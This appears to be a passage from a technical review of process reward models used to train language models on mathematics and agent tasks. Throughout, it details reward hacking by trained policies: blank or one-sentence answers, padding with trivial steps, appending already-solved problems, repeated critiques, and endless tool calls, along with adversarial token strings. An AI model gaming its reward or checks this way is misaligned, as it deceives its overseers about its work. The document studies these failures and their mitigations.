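The edits in *EST-PRM* were fixed in advance. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) instead let a policy learn what a PRM rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

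In the first run, the reward was the last step's score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, which predicts success. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one AIME problem in 30.

To find out what the policy had learned, the team gave it problems from the 2025 AIME and had its solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy 0.641. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's score to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, must have depended on the wording.

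Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content, but almost none of the answers were right, so it isn't evidence of better reasoning. Rephrasing leaves a solution's layout and apparent sophistication largely intact, and the PRM may also reward those. The 43% attributed to wording is more convincing, because rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered scores from the larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. The policy therefore seems to have found and exploited a sensitivity to wording.

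The second run used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, which looks for the first error, and took the minimum step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy responded to every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so it gets a high score, and because it is the only step, its score is also the minimum used as the reward.

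The two failures are consistent with what each kind of label doesn't rule out, as the policy produced elaborate but wrong solutions with a PRM that predicts success and an empty opening with one that detects errors. But the PRMs also differ in size, training data and aggregation rule, and the Qwen PRM's labels came from both rollouts and a judge. The results might have been different if the team had used the minimum step score with the PRM that predicts success, or the last step's score with the one that detects errors.

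The policy was also very weak at these problems from the start. Each group contained hardly any correct solutions, so even a good PRM would have had little to reinforce. The experiment shows that reward can rise without accuracy improving, but it is weaker evidence about policies that often solve the problem.

Tiwari and colleagues also used a PRM's gradients to find meaningless strings of tokens that could sharply raise the smallest PRM's scores for flawed solutions. This worked poorly or not at all on the two larger PRMs.

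Their conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency instead of checking reasoning is too strong for the Qwen PRM. Its score fell by 0.85 on average when they changed the numbers in a problem so that the solution no longer fitted it, and by 0.78 when the solution contained an unfounded assumption. The corresponding drops for Skywork's PRM were 0.45 and 0.15.

A test that paired solutions with unrelated questions is harder to interpret because the paper's text and summary table disagree. According to the text, Skywork's PRM detected the mismatch while Qwen's mostly missed it, but the table shows a larger average drop for Qwen's PRM (0.32) than for Skywork's (0.20).

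### Changing the labels and keeping the solutions

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels. It compares two PRMs trained from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels in the usual way, while the other used reinforcement learning, without the labels, to learn to predict where the first error was. Its reward came from the probabilities that the original model gave to "+" and "−" after each step.

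The team then used each PRM to train three policies on the harder MATH problems with PURE, a method in which the reward is approximately the lowest step score in the solution. With the human-labelled PRM, every policy eventually collapsed and wrote empty or nearly empty answers. This took fewer than 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. With the other PRM, both of these policies completed training without any sign of reward hacking.

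The third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked both PRMs in different ways. This could have been due to the labels or to the way each PRM had trained, so the team built a third PRM. It used the ordinary training method of the first and labels generated by the second:

| Source of the labels | PRM training | What Qwen2.5-7B ended up writing |
|---|---|---|
| People | Supervised | Almost nothing, from about iteration 30 |
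| Language model | Reinforcement learning | One correct opening sentence, from about iteration 100 |
| Language model | Supervised | A full solution written as one long step |

The first and third PRMs differ only in their labels, yet one led the policy to give blank answers and the other led it to write complete solutions in a single step. The team reasonably concludes that the type of hacking depends mainly on the pattern of the labels. This is better evidence than the contrast between the Skywork and Qwen PRMs. However, the experiment covers only one policy, and none of its PRMs learned from rollouts, so it compares two sources of correctness labels.

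The paper doesn't establish why the human labels led to blank answers. The PRM gave blank answers a reward of about 0.65. When there are no steps to score, its output may default to the share of correct steps in its training data, which is about 73% in PRM800K. If the weakest step in a typical attempt scores below 0.65, a policy trained on this reward gets a higher reward by leaving the answer blank.

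The one-sentence answers are easier to explain. For a problem about a parabola through two points, the policy wrote only that it would start by using the points, and the PRM scored this 0.98. Writing the solution as one long step is the least harmful of the three behaviors, since the paper's example solves its problem correctly. But the PRM then gives only one score for the whole solution, so the policy no longer learns which part was wrong.

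The human-labelled PRM was useful before the policy began to hack it. At the last checkpoint saved before hacking, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 45.8% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when trained on final answers and 47.3% when trained with the PRM without human labels. That last PRM had a ProcessBench F1 of only about 48, so a PRM can be a useful training reward without being especially good at finding errors.

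### Splitting steps, merging steps and changing the problem

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw policies exploit step counts in both directions. A judge, Qwen3-32B, had checked each solution in their training data 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. Their best PRM writes a critique before it judges each step and ends with a verdict y on the whole solution, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In one experiment, they rewarded a solution in which the PRM approved k of n steps with:

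0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, responded by dividing simple operations into many small steps. Suppose a failed solution has five steps and the PRM approves three, giving a reward of 0.24. If the policy splits the three approved steps into 18, the PRM approves 18 out of 20 and the reward rises to 0.36, although the mathematics is the same.

A weight of 0.4 does little to limit step splitting when all the attempts at a problem fail, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If half of the failed solutions earn 0.24 and half earn 0.36, their normalized rewards are −1 and +1, the same as if half had been wrong and half right. On the hardest problems, splitting steps can therefore produce as strong a training signal as solving them.

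Another formula gave each approved step in a K-step solution a reward of 1/K and each rejected step −1/K. Each step in a fully correct ten-step solution earns 0.1, while a correct one-step solution earns 1 for its only step. Because the algorithm compared individual step rewards across solutions, the policy wrote whole solutions as a single step.

In the third hack, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. This happened when the team placed no restrictions on the format, and it did not depend on the number of steps. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. The judge's step labels may have been accurate, but they did not prevent this hack because the PRM was checking the wrong problem.

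A policy may still learn from judge labels. With format restrictions and only the PRM's final verdict as the reward, accuracy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward was for answers that matched the known solution. A random reward produced no improvement on the three benchmarks where the team tried it, so the gain from the PRM was probably real. However, the policy received one PRM reward per solution rather than one per step.

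### Repeated critiques and endless checking

Reward hacking also occurs when the process reward depends directly on human writing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to compare two chatbot answers, criticise them and choose one. It received an outcome reward for choosing the answer people preferred and a process reward for making the same criticisms as a human reviewer.

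The team first used recall as the process reward, meaning the share of the reviewer's points that the judge also made. The judge learned to produce as many criticisms as it could. If the reviewer makes three points, a list of twelve that includes all three has a recall of 100%, even though the other nine match nothing. F1, which also counts the share of the judge's points that match, would be 0.4.

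Switching to F1 stopped that, but late in training the judge started repeating identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The team then told the language model that compares the critiques to check for repetition first. They describe this as an engineering observation and give no figures. The policy is a judge and not a mathematics solver, so the case shows how a process reward can fail but not how often this happens in mathematics.

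Agents can repeat actions as well as words. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that an LLM judge rewarded for behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. After the 30th update, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped without committing to a final result. Inspecting footage is reasonable on any given turn, so a judge that scores each turn separately may reward it even if the agent never produces a final result.

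A cruder version is possible in programming. If the judge rewards an agent for repeatedly trying to fix a problem, the agent can look persistent by running the same test command several times. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes this risk and presents checks against it, but doesn't measure how often it happens.

### Choosing among many solutions

Best-of-N can also select for a PRM's mistakes. Suppose 1% of a policy's solutions are wrong but get a near-perfect score. A set of 8 samples contains at least one of them 8% of the time, a set of 64 does 47% of the time, and a set of 500 almost always does. More samples also make a correct solution more likely, so accuracy can rise at first and fall later. The result depends on whether the PRM scores the correct solutions higher than these high-scoring wrong ones.

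Search can make this worse. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-N as the simplest case of beam search, with one round of selection. A longer beam search keeps the highest-scoring candidates after every step, so it has many more chances to continue from a step whose score is too high.

Evidence on PRMs is mixed. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a small Llama model's average accuracy rose from 14.6% with one sample to 31.7% with 256, so drawing more samples did no obvious harm. For larger policies, however, the same PRM gave worse results when it guided several separate beam searches. With 64 candidates, Zhang and colleagues' largest PRM also did worse than an ORM.

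Label noise probably increases the risk. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with general reward models, which score a whole response. One reward model served as the true standard, and others were trained to imitate it on 10,000 to 80,000 examples. When best-of-N used the imitators' scores, the true score sometimes rose with N and then fell. The decline was more pronounced when 25% of the training labels were wrong, and when there were fewer examples. If PRMs behave the same way, errors in rollout labels would make large values of N riskier. But rollout errors are often systematic, so a PRM may learn them as a consistent rule, which a policy or a search could exploit more easily than scattered mistakes.

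## Changes to the reward and the training that limit gaming

The training algorithm converts a PRM's scores into a reward for the policy. Several of the hacks above exploited this conversion, which a team can change while keeping the same PRM and labels.

### Removing the reward for extra steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with a reward of 5 for a correct final answer and a reward for each step equal to its PRM score, between 0 and 1. The PRM was trained on hard rollout labels, with eight rollouts per step.

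The policy began to write many short steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it started with "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97) and ended with steps of one word or symbol. Even those scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole response received a reward of about 146. After one pass through the training data, accuracy on MATH was 11.2%, compared with 24.9% before training and 30.6% for a policy rewarded only for correct answers.

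Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, Clip, sets a threshold η and pays min(q − η, 0) for a step with score q. Steps above the threshold earn nothing and steps below it lose reward, so padding can't raise the total. The second, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step earns only the reward for the answer. In a solution with T steps, the process reward from step t onwards is then:

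(qₜ − qₜ₊₁) + (qₜ₊₁ − qₜ₊₂) + … + q_{T−1} = qₜ

Each step gets credit for its own score and the final answer, however many steps follow. With both remedies, the PRM no longer did harm but added little. Accuracy was 31.4%, compared with 30.6% from rewarding answers alone. Across six models, the average gain over rewarding answers alone was 0.4 points when the policy always chose its most likely next token and 1.2 points when it sampled.

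Clip suits correctness scores better than the value scores used in this experiment. On a hard problem, the chance of success is low at first even if every step is valid, so Clip penalises good early steps. Delta still gives a trivial step more credit than a difficult one if the trivial step scores higher.

### Paying for the change in value

A more common method pays for the change in the opposite direction, as the new value minus the old one. Let V₀ be the PRM's estimate of success before the first step and Vₜ its estimate after step t. If step t earns Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁, the whole solution earns:

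(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_{T−1}) = V_T − V₀

Each step's reward is the change in the estimated value, so when the rewards are summed, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, and cancels. If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, the two steps earn 0.3 and 0.4. Ten restatements between those steps earn nothing if the estimate stays at 0.5.

This is a form of *potential-based reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. They proved that adding such differences to an existing reward doesn't change which policy is best. The guarantee holds only if the final estimate, V_T, adds no reward of its own. If a program checks the answer, the trainer can replace V_T with the result, 1 or 0. Errors in the intermediate estimates then cancel, and the total is the result minus V₀. The policy can't influence V₀.

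Without a check of the finished solution, the total reward depends on the PRM's estimate for that solution. A false but convincing conclusion that raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.9 receives a reward of 0.6, which no later step cancels. Even with a check, an error in the estimate can misdirect training if the algorithm credits each step only with its own change, because the false conclusion still receives 0.6 and the penalty falls on the last step.

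### Which values are safe to use

The values in this calculation can come from a policy other than the one being trained. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the advantages of any policy μ, strong or weak, can serve as the reward. The *advantage* of a step is the value of taking it minus the value of the situation before it, which for text is Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁. If J is a policy's expected success, the expected total advantage of policy π's steps is J(π) − J(μ). Because J(μ) is fixed, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected success.

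Rewarding the values themselves offers no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which the best policy for that reward scores at least 1/3 of a point below the best achievable result on a scale from 0 to 1. A simpler danger in language-model training is that the reward can rank a failed attempt above a successful one. For example, a failed attempt with values of 0.7, 0.7 and 0 totals 1.4, while a successful one with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 1 totals 1.3. If both start from a value of 0.3, their advantages total −0.3 and 0.7, which ranks them correctly.

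A real PRM only approximates the advantage. The theorem limits the resulting loss:

J(best policy) − J(trained policy) ≤ 2H√(Cε) + δ

Here H is the number of steps, ε is the PRM's mean squared error, and δ measures how far training falls short of the highest possible reward. C measures how well the PRM's data covers the steps that other policies might take. Even at C's best possible value of 1, ten steps and a typical error of 0.1 make the first term 2, so the bound is uninformative because success can't exceed 1. To limit the loss to 0.1, the typical error would have to be about 0.005. The theorem identifies the right quantity to reward, but it gives no useful guarantee for a PRM as noisy as those in the earlier sections.

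### Measuring progress with a different model

Choosing μ to be the policy itself adds nothing new. The usual training algorithms already compare an outcome with what the policy normally achieves, which is an estimate of its own advantage. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore measure progress with a second model, the *prover*. This is the idea behind their Process Advantage Verifiers, and it gives each step credit for:

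Q + αA

Q is the policy's chance of success after the step, A is the prover's advantage, and α is a weight. Training can estimate Q from final answers. The algorithm adds only the prover's advantage for the current step, so the differences don't cancel over the rest of the solution as they would in ordinary shaping.

The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong, because A is close to zero when the prover fails after almost any step or succeeds after almost any step. Setlur and colleagues often use a best-of-K version of the policy as the prover. If the policy succeeds with probability p, best-of-K with a perfect selector succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For two steps with p = 0.1 and p = 0.3, these probabilities become 0.34 and 0.76 when K is 4, which doubles the difference between the steps. When K is 32, they become 0.97 and 1.00, and the difference almost disappears, as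 it does for hard labels with many rollouts.

In reinforcement learning with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding the prover's advantage to the reward raised accuracy by more than 7% compared with outcome rewards alone. The policies also reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The smaller model was the better prover for both policies, even though each policy soon became stronger than its prover. When the reward was instead a strong prover's value, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased problem, so its value stays high even though the policy has made no progress.

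This method suits rollout labels because the advantage is a change in one particular model's success rate, which a human annotator can't observe. The team always combined the method with outcome rewards, so the results don't show whether it prevents hacking when no one can check the answers.

### Using the lowest score instead of the sum

For correctness scores, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, reward the policy according to its worst step. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to the worst one the lowest score in the solution. Later steps earn nothing. An invented solution with an error at step 3 shows the difference:

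| Step | PRM score | Credit if later scores are added | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong calculation) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 (conclusion) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

When step rewards are added up, the planning steps get most of the credit even though the solution fails. In the PURE team's experiments, policies trained this way learned to write plans without solving the problem. PURE instead makes the whole sequence of steps leading to the error less likely.

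In practice, the method multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight:

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Here T is a temperature, which the team set to 0.1. The weights add up to 1, and a low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. Apart from this conversion, the training code can stay the same.

With a PRM trained on PRM800K, adding scores caused training to collapse at about step 25. PURE remained stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, using the best saved version of each policy:

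| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Answer checks only | PRM and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The runs in the last column used known answers for only a tenth of the training problems. Their best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which this policy solved nine more than either alternative. Without AMC23, the combined reward averages about 46% and each of the others about 45%. For the other two models, its lead is spread more evenly across the benchmarks. Policies trained with the PRM also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy from answer checks.

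PURE delays hacking but doesn't stop it. Every policy trained on the PRM alone eventually hacked it, in one case at training step 270. Policies wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores such a response before there is any evidence that no solution follows. The table includes only the best checkpoint of each policy, so it leaves out these later failures.

A small change to the algorithm produced another hack. Algorithms usually compare a response's reward with the average reward of other responses, but an early version of PURE used their average reward per step. This penalised solutions with many steps, so the policy began to write each solution as one very long step.

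PURE suits annotated labels because one invalid step invalidates a proof. With rollout labels, the lowest value on a hard problem often comes at the start, before the policy has made progress. PURE would then give no credit to most steps of a successful solution.

### Changing what the reward model learns

Conditional Reward Modeling, the method in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changes both the PRM's training and the reward. Zhang and colleagues train the model to predict hₜ, the probability that step t is the first after which the solution can no longer succeed. Multiplying the values of 1 − hₜ across all steps gives S, the probability that the solution never reaches such a step, just as the product rule multiplies correctness scores.

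For solutions with right answers, training minimises −log S. For a solution that goes wrong at step z, it minimises:

−log(1 − S) − log[ h_z × (1 − h₁) … (1 − h_{z−1}) ]

The first term trains the model to recognize that the solution fails, and the second trains it to identify where. During reinforcement learning, the reward for step t is log(1 − hₜ), so the rewards add up to log S.

The new PRM was trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels and then used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without answer checks, accuracy averaged 48.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for an ordinary PRM and 42.2% for PURE. A policy rewarded only for right answers averaged 43.7%, and combining answer checks with the new PRM gave 49.7%. The two AIME sets have only 30 problems each but contribute a lot to these averages. Without them, the new PRM's lead over answer checks alone shrinks from 4.8 points to 2.3.

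With the ordinary PRM, rewards rose while accuracy fell, and the policy's responses became almost entirely repetitive. The new PRM avoided this during the experiment. Part of the improvement may come from the logarithmic reward, because adding steps never increases it.

Zhang and colleagues justify their reward by the guarantee for potential-based shaping, but this gives no protection in the runs without answer checks. The guarantee is that shaping preserves the best policy for an existing reward, and these runs have no other reward. The policy is maximising the PRM's own estimate that the solution succeeded, so errors in that estimate can still increase its reward.

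The method can use either kind of label, since it needs only the final result and the location of the first error. Marking that location in the training data raised best-of-128 accuracy on MATH problems from 38.2% when no failed solutions were marked to 47.6% when a tenth were and 56.6% when all were. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on *VersaPRM*'s judge labels, and it did best in most of their best-of-N tests outside mathematics. However, their formula assumes that a solution with the right answer contains no errors, so for human labels it would need an extra case for flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

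### Training against deliberate errors

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a second model, the generator, to turn correct steps from reference solutions into wrong ones that the PRM judges correct. The generator's reward is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM's reward is 1 for a correct judgment and −1 for a mistake. The two models take turns training, and the PRM is also trained on correct steps and errors from earlier versions of the generator.

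The errors became more subtle during training. On a problem about rolling a die, the generator first miscounted the odd faces, and later took a plain average of probabilities when the problem required a weighted one.

Juneja and colleagues then used the PRM as a reward for Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy averaged 56.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 49.8% for a reward based on final answers and 52.5% for a PRM trained on labels from tree search. They did not test for reward hacking. The generator changes individual steps in real solutions, so it would not produce a blank response, an appended easy problem or a hundred restatements. The PRM may therefore become better at checking mathematics but remain just as vulnerable to these tricks.

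It also still missed some mathematical errors, especially theorems applied where their conditions didn't hold. In one case, it accepted the use of the alternating series test on a series whose terms did not alternate in sign.

The method trains on correctness labels that come from automatic checks rather than from annotators or rollouts. The checks compare the numbers, key terms and order of operations in the changed step with those in the reference, so the method is practical only where reference solutions exist. The checks could also mistake a valid alternative for an error, which would teach the PRM to reject unusual but correct reasoning. Training two models takes more compute than learning from a fixed dataset, but using the finished PRM takes the same amount.

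### Removing a misleading feature

A less expensive approach leaves the PRM's training alone and corrects its scores afterwards. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into individual features, to find a feature that raises the score for a bad reason. For each step, it sets this feature to different values z and averages the resulting scores according to how common those values are:

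adjusted score = Σ P(z) × score with the feature set to z

Suppose confident wording raises a step's score from 0.5 to 0.9, and 30% of steps have such wording. The adjusted score is the weighted average, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, whether or not the step sounds confident.

The method works with either kind of label because it changes only the finished model. It uses the adjusted scores to choose between reasoning paths, which is easier than reinforcement learning, where a policy in training could exploit another feature that nobody has corrected. Someone also has to decide which features are misleading, and removing one that sometimes reflects good reasoning would discard useful information.

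### Updating the reward along with the policy

PRIME, a 2025 method from Cui and colleagues, needs no step labels and keeps the reward model up to date during training. It starts with two copies of a language model, one fixed and one that learns. The reward for a token is the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give it:

rₜ = β log( p_learned / p_fixed )

The sum of these rewards is the score for the whole solution. Training raises this sum for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, which indirectly gives every token a reward. As the policy writes new solutions, their final answers provide new training data, so the reward model can adapt without new step labels.

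PRIME seems to improve only slightly on rewarding correct answers alone. It averaged 44.5% against 43.7% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and 48.9% against 48.3% in Cheng and colleagues' tests on five benchmarks. Neither gap is convincing, because the two teams' results for PRIME on Minerva Math differ by nine points.

Frequent updates may be important for an implicit PRM. Zhang and colleagues tested a fixed one in beam search on MATH problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and with 100 samples it reached 47.5%, while an ordinary PRM reached 58.0%. PRIME doesn't depend on annotations or rollouts, but it needs a way to check answers.

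### Combining step scores with answer checks

When answers are checkable, the simplest protection is to give a right answer a larger reward than the policy can ever get from the PRM. Gao and colleagues' original reward did not do this, because a right answer earned 5 while the process reward had no upper limit. Delta caps the process reward for a solution at 1, so even a perfectly successful hack earns less than a right answer.

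Answer checks can limit gaming even when only some problems have known answers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a tenth of the problems had answer checks. The policy had no obvious way to tell which ones, so it would have lost reward on them if it had given empty responses everywhere. The PRM still provided most of the training signal. But when every attempt at a problem fails, only the PRM's scores distinguish the attempts, and the policy can still learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

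Answer checks can also miss gaming. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards. At step 361, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended with right answers, so the checker accepted them. The PRM had not learned to penalise repetition, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding reward when repetition was detected didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

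### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without a PRM

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, learned mathematics and programming mainly from automatic checks of its final results. DeepSeek's paper lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts. The team wrote that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that language models did not label them reliably enough, and that human labelling doesn't scale. They added that a learned PRM is prone to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process. They still considered PRMs useful for ranking answers and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

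The evidence at the time supported this decision. Setlur and colleagues reported that earlier rollout-based PRMs improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%. The later experiments in this section produced larger gains, mostly on models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and don't show whether the gains would persist at R1's scale. Splitting and merging steps also follow directly from the first problem DeepSeek named.

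Jia and colleagues prove that learning from total rewards, which doesn't require step labels, needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, provided the data covers the relevant situations. But for a language model, each situation includes all the preceding text, so good coverage may require an enormous amount of data. The theorem therefore doesn't show that outcome rewards are as efficient as step rewards in practice.

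### PRMs in 2026

DeepSeek's objections are weaker for some tasks that researchers now study. An agent's steps are often easy to identify, because each search, command or tool call is a separate action. In *PRO-Step*, the PRM helps select search trajectories for the policy to learn from, so the policy doesn't directly maximise the PRM's score. Gan and colleagues apply their PRM to software tests, where running the test provides a strict check.

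Other systems, such as the one in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, replace a fixed PRM with an LLM judge that reads new trajectories throughout training. This avoids relying on old labels but does not remove the risk of reward hacking, as the video-editing agent showed.

When no program can check the answer, as in Shen and colleagues' work on tutoring, the judge's score often has to define success as well as measure progress. A policy that learns to game that score may look successful by every automatic measure. In the mathematics experiments, researchers recognised hacking because the reward rose while accuracy fell. Tutoring has no such accuracy figure, so developers need people to keep grading samples chosen without using the judge's score.
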